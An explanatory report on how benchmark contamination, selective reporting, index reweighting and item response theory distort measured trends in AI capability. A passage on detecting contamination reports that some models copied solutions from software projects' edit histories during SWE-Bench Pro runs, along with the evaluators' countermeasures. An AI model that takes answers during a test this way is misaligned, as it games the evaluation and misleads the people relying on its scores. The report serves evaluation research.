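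They found near-copies for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. These shares are sensitive to mistakes by the AI judge. With 100 candidate passages per question, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce at least one false match for 63% of the questions. A second check by a stronger model reduced this risk, and for MBPP about 40% of the closest passages counted as near-copies, far too many for error alone to explain. The judge also missed some real near-copies. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, which the Olmo team has since removed.

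To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained models on near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and tested them on both halves. In the most realistic version of the experiment, the near-copies of each question made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without near-copies. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the uncontaminated version got worse during training. The search had found no near-copies of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the result shows what contamination at MBPP's rate could do, not that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

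The simple formula can understate the effect of near-copies because scores rose on the unseen half too. A model may gain points on questions that never leaked because it has learned how the benchmark's questions tend to work. Whether this is a distortion depends on how far the skill extends. In a more concentrated version of the experiment, Olmo 3 improved from 66% to about 86% on MuSR but did not improve on a related test of detective stories, though its score there was close to chance, which might have hidden a small improvement. Near-copies of MBPP raised scores on a separate programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so some of that learning was useful elsewhere.

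Developers can produce similar effects deliberately. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes training on examples chosen to resemble a benchmark's questions, which can act much like memorisation without using any real test question. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this isn't a distortion, because models trained on examples of every common task may be useful even when their skills are narrow. That objection holds if the aim is to measure performance on common tasks, but a trend in general capability would still be distorted, because benchmark scores will improve faster than abilities nobody trained for.

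### Ways to detect contamination

Developers commonly search their training data for text that overlaps with test questions. The filter for GPT-3 looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and the one for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such filters catch exact copies, but Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published ones and found that none removed more than 6.5% of the near-copies in their test. Outsiders usually can't run these searches because most developers keep their training data secret.

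Outsiders can, however, test a model's memory. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models were asked to supply a hidden wrong option from a multiple-choice question. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the question. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies about tasks in that benchmark, with up to 15 turns per task. All three recalled details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Such recall proves that a model saw the material, but it doesn't measure how much seeing it raised the model's score.

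Rewording a benchmark's questions gives a rough measure of contamination. If a model's score falls when the wording changes but the difficulty doesn't, the model was probably relying on memorised text. The method is poor at detecting near-copies of the questions in the training data, because a model that has learned the underlying problem from them will also solve the reworded version.

Newly written questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty are a stronger test. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K in this way. If a model scores 60% on the old test and 50% on the new one, the formula gives *c* = (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 20%. But with 500 questions in each test, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 6 points, so *c* could be from about 8% to 32%. A matched test can also miss training aimed at a benchmark's style, because such training would raise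 both scores.

Instead of writing new questions, evaluators can use ones published after a model's training data ends, such as recent competition problems or software bugs, but their difficulty is harder to match to that of an older test. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six coding models scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but were spread over nearly six points on SWE-rebench's newer problems. The site attributes the difference to contamination. But all six models scored about 80% on the older test, where faulty tasks limited further gains, so a ceiling could have compressed the scores without any memorisation.

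Private tests keep their questions from the public, but rarely from everyone. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the benchmark. The 50 withheld questions allow a direct check for contamination, but an imprecise one, because a score of 50% on them has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

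Finally, an agent may find the answers during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its evaluators prevent this by deleting all edits made after the bug report and blocking network access.

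### Selective reporting

Developers choose which results to publish, and may choose the most flattering. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts and publishes the best score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published one will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If a model's strengths vary across 20 benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points, publishing only the better half makes the model look about 3 points stronger. If developers try more prompts or have more benchmarks to choose from each year, the bias grows and distorts the trend.

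*The Benchmark Trap* recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the team behind the company's 2025 Llama 4 models had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". When scores come from different models, they don't show how any one model available to users performs across the benchmarks.

Differences between developers' scores and independent ones can also have innocent causes. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own run. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone involved in Epoch AI's evaluation suggested that the higher score might reflect extra computation, different software or a vote among several answers. A chart that mixed the two kinds of score could show a false rise or fall of 21 points.

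Independent checks of benchmark results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. For 180 combinations with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' reports contained none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

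*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for the combined effect of selective reporting and training to the test. It estimated models' capabilities once from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from ten that they had not, all created since 2024. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by about a sixth of a year's progress, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that the distortion is not enormous, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The test also compared capability levels at only one time, and a bias that started recently could have a small effect on levels but still account for much of an apparent acceleration.

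### Correcting, bounding and dropping

Analysts can use a test's format to correct for guessing. They can correct for errors in the answer key and copied solutions by repairing the test, then running old and new models on the repaired version. Floors and ceilings are harder to correct for. Converting scores to log-odds helps only while they are some distance from either end of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* keeps only scores between 5% and 95% in its simulations.

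The best available estimate of contamination's effect is usually a range. Suppose scores rise from 50% to 60% in a year, and matched tests suggest that the memorised share, *c*, was at most 10% for the old model and at most 20% for the new one. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (score − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If only the new model had memorised anything, its true success rate could be as low as 50%, which would mean no real progress. If only the old model had memorised anything, its true rate could be as low as 44%, which would mean a real gain of almost 16 points. Assuming that the new model had memorised at least as large a share as the old one narrows the range to between 0 and 11 points. An analyst can treat selective reporting the same way, using the gaps between developers' scores and independent ones to estimate a plausible range.

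A benchmark stops being useful for measuring a trend when the range of possible distortion in its scores is wider than the progress it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified had reached that point by February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to audit 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an older model often failed them, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4%. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 84% for a model that knew none of the solutions. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6 points to its score, as much as the whole six-month gain in the best score.

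OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July after finding the broken tasks. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to set retirement rules in advance. This also protects trend estimates, because an analyst who decides after seeing the results could drop whichever benchmarks undermine a preferred conclusion. Even a justified removal changes which tests are averaged, so the average can change when no model has improved.

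## Averages, weights and linking when benchmarks change

An index that averages several benchmarks gives a broader picture than any one of them, but its maintainers must replace benchmarks as models saturate them. New benchmarks are usually harder, so the average can fall while the models improve. The blogger datamager noticed this in the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

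### The components of a weighted average

The simplest index multiplies each benchmark score, *s*, by a weight, *w*, and adds the results:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, has nine benchmarks in four categories of equal weight:

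| Category | Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
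| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a command-line terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The choice of questions affects the gaps between models' scores. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the remaining 40 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both models always solve the other 30, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set, so leaving out the easy problems would widen the gap from 9 points to 16.

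The index also depends on how scores are converted before averaging. Most components enter the average as percentages, but AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come largely from pairwise comparisons of models' work. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison, so Elo points are a form of log-odds. Artificial Analysis converts them with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A 400-point lead adds 20 points to the component and, at a weight of 15%, 3 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the benchmark's influence without changing its official weight.

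An index also needs a rule for missing scores. Suppose two equally able models would each score 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. With equal weights, a model tested on both gets 50. If the index moves the weight of a missing score to the remaining benchmark, a model tested only on the easy one gets 80. A composite index by Vyas moves weights this way when a model has no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it reduces the problem by first rescaling Epoch scores to the same average and spread as the other components.

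Sometimes a score is missing because a model can't handle some of the questions in a test. Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include images. Artificial Analysis gives text-only models just the text of these questions and still grades them on all 1,000. A model that correctly answered half of the other 728 questions and none of the image questions would score 36%. That score is fair for a user who needs to work with images but too low for one who doesn't.

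### Choosing weights

A consumer price index takes its weights from household spending. If households spend 10% of their budgets on transport, transport prices get a weight of 10%. Benchmarks have no equivalent spending data, and reasonable alternative weights can change the ranking. At their maximum effort settings, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 on version 5.0. Claude Opus 5.5 was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0 and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode 2.0's entire 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points towards GPT-6 Astra, about enough to cancel the lead.

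Some indices base their weights on economic activity. Vyas describes one, the Vals AI Index, that weights sectors by their contribution to US GDP. Finance contributes about $2 trillion and law about $360 billion, so finance counts more than five times as much. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for particular professions, with weights that reflect how often each capability appears in real work. These weights are less arbitrary, but they still depend on a judgement about which benchmark represents which kind of work. A sector's size also doesn't show how much of its work resembles the benchmark.

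Similar benchmarks can give one skill more weight than the maintainers intended. If benchmark-specific strengths are independent and equally variable, an average with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ reduces their effect as much as an equally weighted average of 1/(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²) benchmarks would. This effective number is 8.0 for the nine weights in the Intelligence Index. It would fall to 6.5 if the two Terminal-Bench tests measured exactly the same skill, because they would act as one benchmark with a weight of 25%.

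The two tests have much in common. In both, models work in a terminal with the same agent software and must pass every check to complete a task. The equal category weights don't limit their combined influence, because one test counts as coding and the other as science. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%) but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The tests therefore measure some different skills, so the effective number is probably between 6.5 and 8. Double counting is harder to see in composites like Vyas's, which averages several indices and so counts a benchmark twice if it appears in two of them.

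### How a new set of benchmarks changes the scale

Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, from January 2026, had ten benchmarks. By October, Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced eight of them and revised the other two, so none remained unchanged in version 5.0. Any comparison of the two versions has to go through the versions in between. For example, versions 4.3 and 5.0 share four benchmarks, which carried 40% of the weight in version 4.3 and 35% in version 5.0.

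The size of a point changed as well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points higher at its maximum effort setting than at its lowest in version 4.3, and 29 points higher in version 5.0. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference doubled from 10 to 20 points. The new benchmarks evidently spread these settings further apart, either because they separate models more in general or because long reasoning improves scores on them more.

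Over the same change of version, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Doubling every difference would have widened it to only 6. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, but Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model 12 points behind, as open-weight before its developer had released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. Two benchmarks added in version 5.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for about 7 of the 12 points, because Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 25 and 31 points on them. The new gap may well be a better measure of how the models compare, but it doesn't show that open-weight models fell 9 points further behind in under two months.

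### Linking through a shared model

Suppose model A scores 60% on a set of benchmarks and its successor, B, scores 90%. The maintainers then switch to a harder set, on which B scores 30% and the next model, C, scores 45%. The highest raw score falls from 90% to 45%, although each model is better than the last.

Model B took both sets, so the difference between its two scores can serve as a measure of how much harder the new set is. Chain-linking adds the gain from A to B on the old set to the gain from B to C on the new one. In log-odds:

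- A to B: ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79
- B to C: ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.20 + 0.85 = 0.65

The total gain is 2.44. On the old set, C would be expected to score about 94.5%.

The same four scores support quite different conclusions about the pace of progress if the analyst links them in other units:

| Unit | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C | Implied score for C on the old set |
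|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 15 | 105% |
| Percentage growth | 50% | 50% | 135% |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 0.65 | 94.5% |

Progress was steady in percentage growth, but slowed by half in points and by almost two-thirds in log-odds. Only log-odds give a possible score for C.

Even so, log-odds are comparable across the two sets only if both have the same slope, meaning that a given improvement in capability adds the same amount of log-odds on each. Testing this requires at least two models that took both sets. Suppose A also took the new set and scored 15%. The gain from A to B on that set would be 0.89 in log-odds, half of the 1.79 on the old set. Each unit on the new set would represent about twice as much capability as one on the old set, so C's gain would be 1.31 in the old units instead of 0.65, and the apparent slowdown would be much smaller.

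The link also passes on any error in B's scores. If each set has 500 independent questions, the standard errors of B's scores are 0.15 and 0.10 in log-odds, which combine to about 0.18. Four links of this quality would have a combined standard error of about 0.36. Systematic errors carry over too. If contamination raised B's score on the old set from 85% to 90%, C and every later model would appear 0.46 too far ahead of A. Linking through several models from different developers reduces such errors, though not if all the models were trained on the same leaked questions. An item response model extends this approach by estimating the links from all the available scores at once.

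### Fixed and chained baskets

Price statisticians have a similar problem, because shops keep replacing the products whose prices they track. A fixed-basket index compares the cost of the same quantities of the same goods at two dates:

index = (new prices × original quantities)/(original prices × original quantities)

A fixed-basket price index is easy to interpret, but the basket gradually stops resembling what people buy. A chained index updates the basket regularly, calculates the price change between consecutive periods, and multiplies the changes together.

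When one product replaces another, the overlap method uses a period in which both were on sale. Suppose a £30 kettle replaces a £20 one. The statistician treats the £10 difference as the value of the new kettle's higher quality, so the switch doesn't move the index. If the new kettle later costs £33, the index for kettles rises by 10%. Model B provides the overlap in the example above, but the gap between its two scores reflects a difference in difficulty instead of quality.

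Chaining can introduce an error called chain drift, in which a chained index may not return to its starting value after every price has returned to its original level. This can happen with supermarket data because shoppers stock up during sales, so the fall in price and the later rise get different weights. It can also happen with benchmarks. Suppose model 2 beats model 1 by 1 unit of log-odds on test X and equals it on test Y, while model 3 has the same scores as model 1. If X has a weight of 70% in the first comparison and 30% in the second, the chained changes are +0.7 and −0.3, so model 3 appears 0.4 better than model 1.

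Replacing tests can have a similar effect when the unit is percentage points. On the logistic curve, a model that improves by 4 units, from −1 to 3, raises its score on a fixed test from 27% to 95%, a gain of 68 points. If the maintainers switch halfway to a harder test on which the model again starts at 27%, it gains 46 points on each test, or 92 in total. The switch would make the same progress look about a third faster. Measuring progress in log-odds avoids this particular problem when the tests have equal slopes.

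Running old and new models on the same tests would reveal drift. This works only while the old model can partly solve a test that the new one hasn't saturated, so maintainers need to make the comparison before the models' capabilities are too far apart.

### Adjusting for quality

The overlap method assumes that the difference in price between two products equals the difference in quality. That assumption fails when a new product is better value. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much this matters for the price of using AI models. A matched-model index, which compares the prices only of models on sale in both periods, fell by about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

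Zhu also built a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how prices relate to quality and then tracks the price of a given level of quality. Zhu measured quality with a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. This index fell by about 40% a year, though the 95% interval ran from about 10% to 59%. Developers had hardly changed the prices of existing models but sold better new ones at similar prices, so the matched-model index missed most of the improvement. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in its consumer price index.

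Zhu's estimate of how much rising capability contributed to falling prices depends on the benchmarks that link old and new models. Zhu chose ten of these by a rule set in advance. Each needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after it, and still had to distinguish between the later models. Six of the ten showed signs consistent with contamination. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it roughly halved the estimated contribution under two of three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Capability trends have the same weakness because they also depend on the distances between models. An analyst who checks only that the ranking stays similar when the benchmarks change could miss a large error in the rate of progress.

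### Revisions and archives

Statistical agencies usually announce changes of method in advance and keep old releases available. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics normally treats its headline consumer price index as final once published, but it issues its chained index provisionally and revises it when better spending data arrive.

AI indices change faster and with less notice. Artificial Analysis's detailed version history for its Intelligence Index lists two new sets of benchmarks in September 2026 and another in October. The company gave FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15% on the day it launched. It also regrades models when it corrects a test, as it did for CritPt v2 in November. However, Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI trends, stopped using the index that month because Artificial Analysis had rescored only the newest models for version 5, so the index could no longer show progress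 since 2023.

Artificial Analysis still uses its Intelligence Index to compare current models, but alongside version 5 it launched a separate Progress Index to track progress over time. The Progress Index uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. The charts of progress over time in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use this scale.

Maintainers of a linked index must also decide whether new data may change old scores. In datamager's reconstruction of the Intelligence Index, earlier scores stay fixed when new benchmarks are added. On that scale, the top score rose from 1,571 for GPT-5 to 1,900 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the published top score fell by 8 points over roughly the same period. Fixed scores are easy to cite, but they preserve any early mistake. Epoch AI instead refits its whole index as data arrive, which can correct mistakes but moves earlier scores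 by a few points, according to Globaia.

An analyst needs to know which version a score came from. datamager had to recover old Artificial Analysis leaderboards from the Internet Archive because the firm no longer displayed them. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of AI models, stores the date of each download and checks the index version before updating a score. With such records, an analyst can recalculate a trend from the data available at an earlier date and see how much of a later change came from revisions.

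## Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Exam boards have to compare scores from students who sat different tests. They do this with a family of statistical models called item response theory (IRT). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies IRT to AI models, few of which have been tested on all the same benchmarks.

### The two-parameter model

The ECI assumes that expected scores follow the logistic curve:

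expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability that gives an expected score of 50%), and *α* is the benchmark's slope. Statisticians call this the two-parameter model because each benchmark has two parameters, *D* and *α*.

The slope mostly reflects how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models become able to answer most of them at about the same level of capability, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes it shallow. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

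| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

An analyst who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can work backwards from a score *p*:

*C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*α*

A score of 59% on WeirdML gives a capability estimate of 145.4 + 0.364/0.08 = 149.9, and 72% on ARC-AGI gives 145.4 + 0.944/0.21 = 149.9. The scores are 13 percentage points apart but indicate the same capability.

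Real scores are less consistent across benchmarks. In an earlier version of the index, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an ECI of 138.6, but they scored 40% and 73% on the competition mathematics benchmark OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4o's and GPT-5's results suggest a slope of about 0.22 for that benchmark, so these scores alone would have put the two models about 6 ECI points apart. The ECI therefore needs scores from several benchmarks for each model.

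### Estimating all the numbers together

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so they have to be estimated from the scores along with the capabilities. In the following example, models 1 and 2 have agreed positions of 130 and 150, and everything else is unknown.

| | Model 1 (130) | Model 2 (150) | Model 3 (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark X | 20% | 80% | 90% |
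| Benchmark Y | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Between models 1 and 2, the log-odds on X rise from −1.39 to 1.39. That is an increase of 2.77 over 20 points of capability, so the slope is 0.139. The difficulty of X, which is the capability at the 50% mark, is 140, halfway between the models. On Y, the log-odds rise from −2.20 to −0.41, which gives a slope of 0.090 and a difficulty of 154.5.

Model 3's score on X then implies a capability of 155.9, while its score on Y implies 159.1. No single capability value reproduces both scores exactly. A least-squares fit gives the value that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, here about 158.5. This is closer to the estimate from Y because model 3 is near the top of X, where a large change in capability hardly alters the predicted score.

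This calculation held the difficulties and slopes fixed. In a real fit, model 3's scores would shift them slightly too, because a computer adjusts all the numbers together until the total error stops falling. Once model 3 has a position, it can help estimate the difficulty and slope of a benchmark that has no scores for models 1 and 2. That benchmark needs a score from at least one more model with a known position, because a single score can't determine both numbers. Chains of overlapping scores connect old tests of common sense to research-level mathematics. If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, we couldn't tell from the scores which group was harder.

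### Fixing the location and scale

Even a complete set of scores doesn't determine the zero point or the unit of the capability scale. A capability of 150, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 predict a score of 72%. Adding 1,000 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves the gap between them, and so the prediction, unchanged. Halving both and doubling the slope also changes nothing, since 0.42 × (75 − 72.7) equals 0.21 × (150 − 145.4). Statisticians call this an identification problem, and they solve it by fixing two numbers by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

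In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The ECI instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any other scale converts to it with the formula

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*_Sonnet)/(*C*_GPT-5 − *C*_Sonnet)

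On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 had 2.65 and GPT-4o had 1.77. GPT-4o's ECI would therefore be about 129.

The choice of anchors doesn't affect any predicted score. Epoch AI intends the index to be an interval scale, but whether it is one depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Where a benchmark measures best

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 50% to 52% increases the estimated capability by 0.08/0.21 = 0.4 points. A rise from 95% to 97% increases it by 0.53/0.21 = 2.5 points. If the extra 2 percentage points came from luck or a grading error, the mistake would be more than six times as large near the top of the benchmark as in the middle. In general, for small errors,

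error in capability ≈ error in score/(*α* × *p*(1 − *p*))

If the only error comes from the sample of *n* independent questions, marked right or wrong, the standard error of the capability estimate is 1/√*I*, where

*I* = *n* × *α*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

The quantity *I* is the test's information about a model. It is highest at a score of 50%, so a benchmark measures best near its own difficulty. The slope matters even more, because information depends on its square. The table gives standard errors in ECI points if WeirdML and ARC-AGI each had 100 such questions:

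| Model's true capability | ARC-AGI score | Standard error | WeirdML score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 155 | 88% | 1.5 | 68% | 2.7 |
| 165 | 98% | 3.8 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 175 | 99.8% | 10.7 | 91% | 4.5 |

The steep benchmark is much more precise within about 18 points of its difficulty, and the shallow one is more precise beyond that. An index that covers many years needs either shallow benchmarks or a series of steep ones at different difficulties. Information from independent benchmarks adds up, so the two scores together would give a standard error of 1.3 points for a model at 155.

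How fast precision falls near the ceiling depends on the kind of error. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, estimates that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The margin grows about fivefold because the post assumes that the error in the score is equally large at every level. If all the error came from the sample of questions, the margin would grow only to about ±1.7. Errors from faulty answer keys and software differences don't necessarily shrink near the top, so the true margin at 95% is probably between ±1.7 and ±4. The post cautions against relying on its exact curves, which come from a very simplified model.

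### The original fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has one unknown parameter and each benchmark has two, for a total of 255, or 253 after fixing the location and scale. That leaves about five scores per unknown parameter. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

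Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different software for different models. When a model had several scores from different settings, the researchers kept the highest, which favours models that more people have tested. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and they limited the main analysis to data from 2023 onwards because earlier results were sparse.

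They fitted the statistical model by least squares with a small penalty on extreme parameter values. Without a constraint like this, an AI model that scored 100% on every benchmark would have an infinite estimated capability, because raising the estimate would always bring the predictions slightly closer to 100%.

The fitted model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was about 10 percentage points, so it describes general ability much better than it predicts any one result. The ability estimates also predicted outside data from METR on time horizons. A formula fitted to about 60% of the AI models in that data predicted the logarithm of the time horizon for the rest with an *R*² of 0.85. The same test using individual benchmarks gave a median *R*² of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data.

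Ho and colleagues varied several of their choices to see whether the results would change:

- Fixing the scale with a different benchmark made little difference.
- Admitting models with fewer scores produced more outliers, whose capabilities looked implausibly high or low.
- In 100 fits that each left out a random selection of benchmarks, the median growth rate at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.43 to 0.64.
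- Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42.

Leaving out benchmarks at random is a weak test of how the choice of benchmarks affects the results. If most of the available benchmarks favour mathematics and coding, most random selections will too.

They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about equally well, with an *R*² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve. But a rise from 95% to 97% represents the same gain as a rise from 50% to 52% on the line, and more than six times as much on the logistic curve. The data are therefore weak evidence of how far apart two models are when both score near the top of a benchmark.

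The difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks were also uncertain. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but give little information about how hard. The researchers thought these estimates were probably too high.

### Simulated accelerations

An index could in principle reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which is hard to see in separate benchmarks that saturate at different times. To test how quickly an index could detect one, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which they knew when progress accelerated. In a typical simulation, they spread 600 models evenly over ten years. Capabilities rose at a steady rate until 2027 and at twice that rate afterwards, while the difficulty of the 30 benchmarks kept rising at the original rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks.

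They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

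The procedure also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose the chance of a real acceleration is 20%, and the procedure catches 90% of real ones. Real detections would then occur 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9) and false alarms 30% of the time (0.8 × 0.38), so only about 37% of alarms would be genuine. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. On the real data, the procedure found that the slope had increased by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just below their threshold of 2.

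These simulations were also easier than reality because the artificial scores came from the same one-dimensional logistic model that the researchers then fitted to them. Real data contain leaked questions, specialised models and benchmarks that developers have deliberately targeted, any of which could delay detection or cause more false alarms.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI turned the method into a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the original paper, but Epoch AI describes the ECI as an independent product. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry replaced the index's estimation method with a Bayesian one. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change provides better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

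A Bayesian fit produces a range of values with probabilities attached for each unknown, whereas a least-squares fit produces a single best value. It starts from prior distributions, which describe how plausible different values are before seeing the scores. It combines these with a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed scores for any set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values for all the unknowns, and sets that are consistent with both the priors and the scores turn up most often. Epoch AI publishes the average of a model's capability draws as its ECI. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws. If the assumptions are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's true capability is inside it.

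For the likelihood, Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If *μ* is the expected score and *s* is the benchmark's noise level,

score ~ Beta(*μφ*, (1 − *μ*)*φ*), where *φ* = (1 − 4*s*²)/(4*s*²)

This gives scores a standard deviation of 2*s*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)). With a noise level *s* of 0.1, *φ* is 24, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% but only 4.4 at 95%. Least squares, by contrast, weights a 4-point miss equally at both levels.

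Sampling alone would produce the same spread on a test of 25 independent questions. Most benchmarks are much longer, but *s* also includes variation from differences in test conditions and from individual models' particular strengths.

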